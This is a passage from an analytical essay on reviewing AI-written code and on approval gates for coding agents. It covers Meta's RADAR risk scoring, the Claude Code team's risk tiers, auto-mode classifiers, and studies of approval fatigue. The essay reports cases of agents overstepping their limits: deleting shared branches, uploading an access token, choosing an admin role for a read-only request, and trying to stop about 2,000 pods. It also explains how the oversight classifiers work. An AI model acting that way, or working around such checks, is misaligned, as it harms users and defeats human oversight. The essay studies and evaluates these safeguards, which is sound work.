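Most of these findings come from code that people wrote before coding agents existed, but recent experiments suggest that some still apply. In *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and to accept or reject a proposed revision. The researchers varied how complex the code was, whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI, and whether the revision was correct. Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically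 supported effect, so reviewers seem to struggle with complex code in much the same way whoever they think wrote it.

Labelling code as AI-generated may still change how long reviewers look at it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and rotated the labels so that different participants saw the same passage with and without one. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, spending about 15 seconds (60%) more on a 25-line passage. Many said that they had reviewed labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length, which suggests that they didn't read it more closely. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure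 how many of them participants caught, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

Experience may not protect reviewers from being too easily persuaded either. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) gave 173 programmers AI-generated solutions to a coding problem, with or without explanatory comments, and measured how closely each programmer's own submission resembled the AI's. The comments affected how much of the AI's code programmers adopted, whatever their expertise. These programmers were writing code, not reviewing it, but a reviewer of an agent's pull request also sees fluent explanations beside the code.

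Reviewers also tend to approve agent-written code more often as they review more of it. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The size of agents' pull requests hardly changed. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

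Yu and colleagues think that habituation explains this best: reviewers approve a run of acceptable changes and gradually check less carefully. However, the study didn't measure code quality, and the agents were updated during the period. Better code would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments, so the drop in comments doesn't show that reviewers became less careful. If habituation is the cause, the most practised reviewers of AI-written code could be the least careful, which may parallel the Chromium OS result. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many agent changes, but rotation sends changes to people who know the code less well.

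Of the older findings, the one about familiarity with the author probably carries over least to AI-written code. Two developers who review each other's work for a year learn which mistakes the other tends to make. But when an agent writes the code, the person who submits it may have made few of the choices in it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what appear to be the same practitioners as *Who Pays the Review Cost?* did. When respondents judged AI-written pull requests, they emphasized the author's track record and knowledge of the subsystem less. They looked instead at the prompt writer's expertise and whether the change was small.

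They also relied more on their own understanding when reviewing AI-written changes. About 55% said that working through the critical cases themselves was what most often convinced them to approve an AI-written change, compared with 29% for a human-written one. When part of a change remained uncertain and they had no time to verify it, 44% said they would block an AI-written change and 19% a human-written one. These figures are self-reported, and the eye-tracking study shows that self-reports can be wrong. But a reviewer who has to work through the critical cases alone needs to know which cases are critical, which depends on knowing the system.

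The work left to human reviewers may also require more of this knowledge. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports 24 interviews and a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. It found that AI is moving human reviewers towards questions of design and intent, such as whether a change should exist. Developers who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. The strategies they found most useful included doing more of the checking earlier and saving reviewers' attention for the most important concerns.

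### What familiarity and rank are worth

The Chromium OS figures allow a rough estimate of the value of familiarity. Suppose that a randomly chosen peer catches 50% of harmful changes. If the odds ratio of 1.83 applied, someone who had taken part in all of the file's earlier reviews would catch about 65%. It is worth choosing the familiar reviewer over the peer when

**p × (d_familiar − d_peer) × L > extra cost of the familiar reviewer**

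If a change has a 2% chance of being harmful and the loss would be 1,000 minutes, the familiar reviewer saves an average of 0.02 × 0.15 × 1,000 = 3 minutes, which would not justify even a short wait. If the loss would be 100,000 minutes, the saving is 300 minutes, and waiting until the next morning could be reasonable. The ratio comes from security defects in one project and may not reflect cause and effect, so the exact figures are unreliable. But any advantage in d is multiplied by L, so the choice of reviewer matters most for changes that could do great harm.

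The same calculation for rank requires the difference in catch rate between a senior and a junior reviewer who know the code equally well, which none of these studies provides. I wouldn't put a figure on it, but the Microsoft plateau and the Chromium OS results both suggest that the difference is smaller than people who write sign-off rules assume.

Senior engineers can help in ways that a catch rate doesn't measure. They may find it easier to refuse a change close to a deadline, and they often know which other systems depend on the one being changed. That knowledge is a form of familiarity, and an organisation can seek it directly by requiring approval from the affected code's owner, as GitHub's code-owner feature does. The owner will often be senior anyway. Owners can also become overloaded, so the requirement works best when each file has several people who know it well and low-risk changes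 are exempt.

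## Scoring a whole change by its likely harm

To exempt low-risk changes from review, an organisation must be able to recognise them before they merge. It can list sensitive files, but this treats every edit to a listed file alike, so a corrected comment in the login code waits as long as a rewritten password check. Meta and Anthropic instead estimate the risk of each change as a whole and use the estimate to help decide how many people, if any, must approve it.

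### From code freezes to risk scores

*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large, unnamed technology company where engineers submit tens of thousands of changes a day. The company used to freeze its code during major revenue events such as the holiday season, so that nobody could merge anything. The freezes reduced risk but delayed harmless changes along with harmful ones, and the company has since moved to what it calls dynamic risk management.

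Meta originally built its Diff Risk Score to let low-risk diffs land during a freeze. A machine-learning model trained on past diffs, including those that caused severe incidents, estimates how likely a new diff is to cause one. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024) tested early versions. Meta's three levels of restriction held back the riskiest 5%, 10% or 50% of diffs, and the researchers measured what share of the incident-causing diffs each level would have caught. They compared a regression model, a fairly simple statistical formula, with language models adapted to the task. The last column of the table multiplies the regression model's results by the improvement the researchers reported.

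| Share of all diffs held back | Share of incident-causing diffs held back, regression model | The same, language models |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

Holding back 5%, 10% or 50% of diffs at random would, on average, catch the same share of the harmful ones. Even the regression model caught nearly four times as many as random selection when it held back 5%. But when it held back 10%, it still missed more than two thirds of the diffs that caused severe incidents. A score like this is good at finding a large pool of fairly safe changes, but much less good at picking out the few dangerous ones.

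### How RADAR handles a diff

RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) relies on the first of these strengths. It uses the score to find diffs that can skip human review and sends the rest to people as before. Adams and colleagues describe its stages.

RADAR first classifies a diff by whether it came from a person or a bot. Some bots run deterministic scripts that make the same mechanical edit in many places, such as tidying the lines that import other code. Engineers approve the script once, and its diffs then skip the risk score and the AI review. When a language model writes the edits, each diff can turn out differently, so each one has to go through the later checks. This includes diffs that Meta's agent produces from runbooks.

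RADAR then checks whether the diff is eligible. Besides open-source and financial-reporting code, it excludes drafts, diffs that need an additional review or that a reviewer has already rejected, and diffs that contain certain phrases or touch certain files. It permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas. It also excludes any runbook with a word such as "test" in its name, so that an agent can't alter the test infrastructure without human oversight. This precaution is sensible because RADAR itself depends on those tests.

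The diff's risk score must then fall below a threshold that depends on the diff's source. If it does, an AI reviewer reads the code and sorts each edit into safe categories, such as deleting unused code or adding tests, and risky ones, such as logic errors, security holes and large structural changes. The reviewer accepts the diff only if every edit is in a safe category and the reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. The earlier checks use file paths and other metadata, which don't show what the code does, so they may rate a diff that deletes 3,000 unused lines as riskier than a two-line diff with a logic error.

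The last stage, deterministic validation, runs automated checks, such as tests, that follow fixed rules and involve no language model. A bot's diff that passes everything lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author whose diff passes can land it immediately, and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If the diff also meets a stricter set of criteria, nobody has to review it. The author can always choose to wait for a human reviewer instead.

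A diff that fails any check goes to ordinary human review, so a safe diff that RADAR wrongly rejects only gets the review it would have had anyway. Wrongly accepting a harmful diff is much worse, because no person sees it before it lands unless someone steps in during the delay. It therefore makes sense to require a diff to pass every check, even though each additional check rejects more safe diffs.

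### What P5, P20 and P50 mean

Meta expresses its thresholds as percentiles of risk score. At P5, only the 5% of diffs with the lowest scores qualify, and at P50, the half with the lowest scores qualifies. Human authors get P5 by default, most AI sources get P20, and runbooks on an approved list, which have a good safety record, get P50.

So a diff at the 40th percentile can land without human review if it comes from an approved runbook, but not if an engineer wrote it. One likely reason Meta gives its agents more freedom than its engineers is that a runbook makes the same type of edit again and again. Its record is therefore a good guide to its next diff, while an engineer's next diff could be almost anything. Meta also caps each runbook at between 10 and 2,000 diffs a day, which limits the damage if a reliable one starts producing bad diffs.

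Each organisation within Meta can change these default thresholds. One has relaxed its threshold for bots so far that the score hardly matters and the AI reviewer does most of the screening.

A percentile is a relative measure, so the risk at a given percentile can change over time. Suppose Meta ranks each diff against other recent diffs, and engineers and agents all begin to submit work that is twice as likely to cause an incident. Just as many diffs would skip review, and twice as many of them would cause incidents. The threshold can also become too strict. If agents submit thousands of trivial diffs, these fill the lowest percentiles, and an engineer's small fix that used to qualify to skip review at P5 no longer does, although it is no riskier than before. An organisation that uses percentiles should therefore also track how many incidents the unreviewed changes cause, and adjust the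 threshold when that number changes.

### RADAR also looks at the submitter

RADAR's decisions depend mostly on the change, but its conditions on a human author's role, tenure and on-call duty depend on the submitter. These conditions have little to do with seniority. The role condition covers software engineers and their managers, data engineers, data scientists, and anyone else who has committed more than ten diffs in the past year. The tenure requirement applies only to interns. A first-year engineer on an on-call rotation is as eligible as a principal engineer, and more eligible than a director who isn't on one. The on-call condition is probably the most useful, because it ties each unreviewed diff to someone whose team has to deal with the consequences.

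Meta looks much more closely at a runbook's record. Besides going 60 days without a production incident, a runbook must have had few reverts and few rejections by human reviewers in that time, and must have landed a minimum number of diffs. Without the minimum, a new runbook could qualify on a perfect record of only three diffs.

A standard rule of thumb shows how much a clean record is worth. If n diffs have caused no incidents, the true incident rate could still plausibly be as high as

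**3 / n**

at 95% confidence. Suppose that on average one diff in 500 causes an incident. To show that a source is no worse than average, it would need about 1,500 diffs without an incident. A runbook at the highest daily limit can land that many in a day. An engineer who lands ten diffs a week would need almost three years, and in a 60-day window would land only about 86, which leaves an incident rate of up to 3.5% plausible.

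A track record is therefore much better evidence about a busy bot than about a person, regardless of which writes better code. But the calculation assumes that the source stays the same. If Meta replaces the language model behind a runbook, the old record may not apply to the new model.

### A score that flags 10% and catches 60%

Adams and colleagues illustrate the aim of the Diff Risk Score with a hypothetical model that flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The example helps show what such a score can do. Suppose engineers and agents submit 10,000 changes, of which 20 would cause an incident.

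| | Changes | Would cause an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Not flagged | 9,000 | 8 | about 0.09% |
| All | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |

A flagged change is more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but 988 of the 1,000 flagged changes are harmless. Reviewers will find nothing seriously wrong with nearly all of them, which could encourage the habituation described earlier.

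"Catching" a change here only means flagging it, and a reviewer still has to find the fault. If reviewers find the fault in 70% of the harmful changes they review, reviewing only the flagged changes would prevent about 8 of the 20 incidents, while reviewing all 10,000 changes would prevent 14. The score would give the organisation 60% of the benefit of full review for 10% of the work, but more than half of the incidents would still happen.

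Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the loss. Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and an incident takes up 10,000 minutes of staff time. Reviewing the flagged changes takes 15,000 minutes and saves 12 × 0.7 × 10,000 = 84,000 minutes. Reviewing the others takes 135,000 minutes and saves only 8 × 0.7 × 10,000 = 56,000 minutes, so it isn't worthwhile.

The earlier test, p × d × L > c, gives the cut-offs. A flagged change is worth reviewing if an incident would cause a loss of more than about 30 hours, and an unflagged change if the loss would be more than about 400 hours. The score therefore affects the decision for any loss between 30 and 400 hours. In the earlier example, where juniors made twice as many mistakes as seniors, rank affected the decision only for losses between 9 and 18 hours. A score of this quality is useful for a much wider range of changes than a person's rank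 is, because it separates safe changes from risky ones far more sharply.

However, the score estimates only how likely an incident is, not how severe it would be, so two diffs with the same score may put very different things at risk. If a failure in the payment code would mean 100,000 lost minutes, even an unflagged change to that code is worth reviewing. Teams that use a risk score therefore also need a list of code where people review every change, whatever its score. RADAR's exclusions serve this purpose for some kinds of code.

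### What RADAR's results show

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them, handling up to 25,000 in a day. The diffs it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other diffs and caused production incidents one fiftieth as often. Their median time in review, including the wait for it to start, was 35% shorter than that of human-reviewed diffs. The paper also reports that the median time to close a diff fell by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed diffs took several times as long to close.

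These results show that a company can land hundreds of thousands of changes this way without an obvious increase in failures. They don't show that RADAR reviews code better than people do, because RADAR selects diffs that were already unlikely to cause trouble. In the worked example, the unflagged changes have less than a thirteenth of the incident rate of the flagged ones before anyone reviews either group. With the language models tested in 2024, the safer half of diffs had about an eighth of the incident rate of the riskier half. RADAR then adds other filters, such as excluding sensitive files and accepting only edits that its AI reviewer recognises as safe. Selection could therefore account for much, and possibly all, of the fiftyfold difference.

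The paper's method of calculating the rates may also make RADAR look safer than it is. It divides reverts and incidents by the number of diffs that RADAR reviewed, including more than 200,000 that RADAR did not land. Some of those may never have landed at all, and a diff that never lands can't cause an incident. If every revert and incident came from the diffs that RADAR landed, the incident rate per landed diff would still be very low, at about one thirty-first that of other diffs, but the revert rate would be much less impressive, at a little over half the rate for other diffs.

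A footnote provides more relevant evidence about how much human review would have added, which is what an organisation needs to know. Domain experts examined each incident and, if the wording means what it appears to, concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. But the experts were judging in hindsight, when it's easy to conclude that a subtle fault was too subtle for anyone to find.

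Meta could settle the matter with a trial in which human reviewers first check a random half of the diffs that RADAR is about to land. Incidents are so rare among these diffs that comparing them between the two halves would require a very large number of diffs, but comparing reverts would give an answer sooner.

The evidence on where to set the threshold is weaker still. Meta relaxed one threshold from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved 60% of eligible diffs. Adams and colleagues conclude that this did not make the system less safe. But they don't give the earlier approval rate, and the revert and incident rates they cite cover all the diffs RADAR has reviewed, including those from before the threshold was relaxed. They also acknowledge that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

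Adams and colleagues also mention a drawback that revert rates don't measure, which is that engineers miss a chance to learn about each other's code when no person reviews a diff. They think Meta loses little so far, because the diffs RADAR handles differ from the ones people usually review, but they expect that this could change as RADAR takes on more.

### The Claude Code team's risk tiers

Anthropic has moved in the same direction over a shorter period. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced an AI review tool for its coding agent, Claude Code. At that point the tool could comment on pull requests but not approve them, and Anthropic described approval as "still a human call". In July 2026, the software developer Simon Willison reported that people still reviewed critical changes to Claude Code manually, while the team increasingly relied on automated review for the product's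 "outer layers". By October, some changes needed no human approval.

*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the team's process. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code. Before Claude opens a pull request, it runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the work without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review covers security, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

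A classifier then assigns the change to a risk tier, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to some file paths always need a person's approval. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a blog post by a developer who uses a similar process, these paths include billing, the program that updates Claude Code on users' machines, and the files that configure automated tests. An agent's approval never counts as a person's, which rules out the kind of approval Manji found at Bashi AI, at least if agents can't use people's accounts.

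After the merge, Anthropic releases the new version to its employees first, then to the public in stages. Many changes have a flag, a switch that turns a feature off without altering the code. The team says it invested heavily in making mistakes quick and easy to undo. This lowers L, so fewer changes are worth a person's time to review.

The team wants most pull requests to involve at most one human, who can be the author, without any rise in reverts or incidents. It counts both the time people spend reviewing code and the time they spend fixing what bad code breaks. If review time falls but the rate of reverts or incidents rises, the team considers that it has only moved the work. This is the same comparison as p × d × L > c, applied to the whole process instead of to each change.

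Wang reports that merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team later reverted fell by over 40%. The number of reverts may still have risen. For example, a hypothetical team that merges 1,000 changes and reverts 5% has 50 reverts, but if it then merges 2,000 and reverts 3%, it has 60. Users experience the number of failures, not the percentage, so a team whose output is growing this fast should track both.

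It is also hard to tell what caused the improvement. The team changed several things in its process, and the mix of pull requests may have changed too. If agents submitted more small fixes in September than in June, the reverted share would fall even if review had not improved. Engineers can also deal with a faulty feature without a revert, by switching it off with a flag or repairing it with a new change. As these options become easier, the reverted share can fall while the share of faulty changes stays the same.

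Removing human reviewers from many changes did not quickly lead to many reverts in this team, which had extensive tests, staged releases and fast rollback. A team without these safeguards would take a larger risk by using the same tiers.

### Criticism from practitioners

Paddo agrees with the tiers and the principle behind them, but objects that every AI reviewer in the process is Claude. The agents that look for bugs, the ones that vote on the findings and the one that checks security may therefore all miss the same things.

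The catch rate depends heavily on whether the reviewers miss the same bugs. Suppose each AI reviewer catches 70% of serious bugs. If their misses are unrelated, two reviewers together catch 1 − 0.3² = 91%, and five catch 99.8%. If all five have exactly the same blind spots, they still catch only 70%. The rate for several copies of a model must lie in between, and the number of votes alone doesn't show where.

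Paddo's tests suggest that the overlap can be large. When models from different companies repeatedly attempted the same coding tasks, one version of Claude failed the same two tests in all four runs, while a Gemini model passed them every time. An OpenAI model omitted the same instruction in all four runs, but a smaller Claude model never omitted it in 80 runs. Every company's model failed on one task, so using a different model doesn't always help.

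Paddo has a model from a second company review changes after Claude has reviewed them. The logs for five weeks in September and October contain 51 of these second reviews, and 29 found at least one serious bug. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and another let a user read someone else's files. About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong, and Claude discarded them after checking the code.

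The 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews, so these figures do not mean that Claude misses serious bugs in more than half of changes. Claude also ran at a medium effort setting, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after its review. The figures include no comparison with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. Paddo calls the result "a signal, not a benchmark", which seems right. Still, a second model is cheap to add, and a team can check within a few weeks whether it finds anything new.

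The Claude Code team has described other problems. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight as agents found and fixed one problem after another. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also mentions a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change, and a control the team says it does not yet have.

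InfoQ's headline refers to a more basic disagreement. The team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of Claude Code's codebase, and practitioners have been testing whether a team can work that way. No one person understands all of a large program, so the claim may describe most big projects. But the Chromium OS study found that reviewers caught more security defects in files whose earlier changes they had reviewed. If people read only the riskiest changes, they may gradually lose the familiarity that helps them review those changes. A team can guard against this by having a few people work regularly on each path that always needs a person.

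Paddo also praises the Claude Code team for turning each past incident into a test for its AI reviewer, which few teams do. The team drops any change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or underlying model unless the new version scores higher on these tests. The scores give the team a rough measure of d for the reviewer, although past incidents may not resemble future ones. Organisations rarely have anything comparable for their human reviewers.

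### When the team writes the tiers itself

In November 2026, Anthropic began offering its customers a similar process. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review*, reports the beta launch of agents that review pull requests, fix them and approve them under a policy. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Ship*, considers the approvals the most delicate part, because Claude itself may decide whether a change can go ahead.

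Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes the policy as a file of rules in which a team sets how many people must approve changes to each part of the code. Billing code might need two people, for example, and sample data for tests might need one person once Claude's review has passed. If several rules apply to a change, the strictest one counts. A rule can also depend on the number of lines changed, on who opened the pull request, or on a classifier's answer to a question such as how risky the change is. The same file can therefore contain both change-based and submitter-based rules.

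The number of lines is the easiest of these to measure and probably the most misleading. In Anthropic's internal use, its review tool found problems in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and in 31% of those with fewer than 50. Small changes have problems less often, but those problems can be just as serious. Anthropic reports that a one-line change to a live service looked routine, the kind that normally gets a quick approval, but would have stopped the service from authenticating anyone. A reviewer that read the code flagged the change as critical, but a rule exempting short changes would have let it through.

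A policy can also allow more than the people who wrote it intended. The author of a pull request can count as one of its required approvers, so a rule that requires one person's approval may not require anyone else to look at the change. If the rule requires no human approval and a bot wrote the change, the change can merge without any person seeing it. Where GitHub requires one approval, Claude's can meet that requirement. A rule that allows Claude to approve changes does not by itself start a review, so Claude can approve a change that no person or AI has reviewed, unless the team also makes approval depend on a review.

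A team can find many of these gaps before they matter. In observe mode, the tool shows what the policy would decide for each pull request but normally blocks nothing. The team can run it this way for a month or two while people review everything as before, then look at the changes that someone later had to revert. If the policy would have let many of them merge without human review, its tiers are too loose.

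## Checking single actions by reversibility and privilege

A policy for pull requests doesn't cover the commands an agent runs before it submits anything, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives other examples from the company's internal incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) from a shared repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a production database. In each case the agent was trying to help but took more initiative than the user intended.

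An organisation therefore needs approval gates on single actions as well as on finished code. Rules based on rank are hard to apply at these gates, because agents can ask for permission hundreds of times a day and no senior engineer can respond to requests on behalf of every junior. The person who gave the agent its task almost always decides whether to approve the action.

Developers say they judge these requests largely by what the action does. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners about permissions. About 77% check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain privileges, and 98% are more willing to allow an action that only reads. More than half (56%) would never give an agent root access, meaning full control of the machine, and 23% would never let it delete anything.

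In practice, the developer also matters a great deal. When Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers give their agents, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, compared with only 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning. Developers who gave more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. A manual gate may be strict or loose depending on the developer, even though nobody designed it to depend on who submits the change.

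### How auto mode decides

Claude Code originally asked the user for permission before almost every command and file edit. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, answers most of these requests instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the mode as an optional research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation.

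Claude Code first applies any rules the user or organisation has written, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a person's approval. Auto mode ignores the broadest permissions, such as one that lets the agent run any command, because they would let the commands that could do the most damage bypass the classifier.

If no rule settles the matter, Claude can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, except for some protected files. Reading a file does not change it, and version control can usually restore an edited one. Nearly everything else, including most commands and network requests, goes to the classifier. The table shows the main default outcomes.

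| What happens | Examples |
|---|---|
| The action runs without a check | Reading a file, editing code in the project folder |
| The classifier normally allows it | Installing software the project already lists, deleting a job that Claude started in the same session |
| The classifier blocks it unless the user specifically asked for it | Releasing to production, mass deletion in cloud storage, granting access rights, overwriting a repository's shared history |
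| The classifier always blocks it | Sending the organisation's code or secrets to an outside destination |

These defaults mostly depend on an action's reversibility, privilege and scope. None of the documented defaults depends on the user's job level. Some of the blocks also protect the approval gates for finished code. Claude may not approve its own pull request, merge one that no person has approved, or switch off the automated tests. But by default it may push straight to the main branch of the repository it is working in, so a team that relies on code review needs to configure the repository to reject unreviewed changes.

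A user can clear most blocks, but only by asking for the specific action. In an example from Anthropic's guidance on configuring the classifier, asking Claude to "force-push this branch" authorises it to overwrite the repository's shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not. The user still makes the risky decision, but in advance. No request in auto mode clears the block on sending out code or secrets, so users who want to do that must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

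The user can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling Claude not to release anything until they have looked at it. The classifier treats such an instruction as a reason to block the action, but the instruction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so a written rule that forbids the action is safer.

Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and the results because they may include hostile instructions from a file or web page. This leaves the classifier with less information about what a command will affect. If the user never mentioned a particular job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

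When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user again. In an unattended run there may be nobody to ask, in which case the blocked action doesn't run.

Other companies have built similar gates. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and the network. When it requests access beyond the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request. Cursor, another coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats that use it are interrupted at least once. Some proposals for overseeing AI models that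 may be untrustworthy also apply closer checks to outputs assessed as riskier.

### A request for read-only billing access

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control over the account. The classifier blocked the action because the rights the role would grant didn't match the request.

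A gate that checked only reversibility might have allowed this, since an administrator can withdraw a role in a minute. But until someone does, whoever holds the role can delete data or give others access, and those actions may be impossible to undo. The possible loss from granting access depends on everything that access allows. The mistake would also have been easy to miss, because the billing page would have worked as the user wanted. Amazon also blamed the Kiro interruption on a role with the wrong access rights.

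This kind of check only compares the access a task needs with the access the action grants. Nobody has to estimate the chance of an incident, as they would to give a whole change a risk score. The comparison is easy for billing data, and harder when the user asks for something vague, such as fixing a failed release.

Another of Anthropic's examples concerns scope. During a long session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs). It had also queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors that were training AI models. The classifier blocked the commands before they ran. Anthropic chose these examples, so they show what the classifier can catch but not how often it does.

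### Approval fatigue

People who answer many permission requests may stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action and 39% of plans for a whole task.

The low figure does not prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. The two figures also measure somewhat different things. A user who rejects a plan can tell Claude what to change, so many of the 39% may have wanted a better plan rather than a safer one. Still, a plan lets the user make one decision about the purpose of the work, and that purpose is easier to judge than the fortieth command needed to carry it out.

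Many users have turned off some or all permission requests. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

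More experienced users therefore tend to approve fewer actions manually. They may be complacent, or they may have learned when the agent is reliable. Wu and colleagues point out that experienced users of Claude Code also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that some of them watch the work instead of approving each step. Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

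Even an attentive person may be unable to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request showed the command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. The reports cover only cases that people complained about, so they don't show how often approval fails.

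One remedy, which *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes, is to run the command in a sandbox first and show the approver a summary of what it changed. The median summary was 0.9 kilobytes, or very roughly 150 words, while the full record was 62.5 kilobytes. The approver in these tests was a model, and it took about as long to decide with the summary as without it. A person could read 150 words before approving a risky database command, but not before approving each of 200 commands in a day.

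### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence that a classifier does better than a user is an experiment it published in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

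Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the dangerous command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many times the two disagreed, and the rest of this table follows from that number.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 | 910 |
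| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the missed commands looked less alarming. A second check adds little if it fails on the same cases as the first, as with several copies of the same AI reviewer.

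The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous request appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest from the start, and part of the drop would reflect that difference between testers rather than fatigue.

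The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to engineers in general for other reasons too. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a change it wanted to make. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't destroy their own data or cause an outage for their colleagues. An engineer who knows that a command targets the company's live database has more information than the testers had, and more reason to stop. Anthropic also doesn't report results by seniority, so the experiment can't show whether senior engineers catch more than junior ones.

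The catch rate also doesn't measure how often a classifier blocks harmless actions, so one that blocked everything would catch 100%. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented.

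Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. At these rates the classifier would stop about 8 of the 10 and wrongly block about 40 harmless actions, which the agent would have to attempt another way. People with the testers' catch rate would have to answer 10,000 requests and would stop one or two of the dangerous actions. The classifier doesn't need to be very accurate to be the better choice here.

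### How people do with fewer and clearer requests

People caught problems at a much higher rate in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time.

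The two experiments measured different things, since one involved an unwanted lounge pass and the other a dangerous command. But it probably also helped Yan's participants that they saw only 18 requests and that each one described in plain language what would happen.

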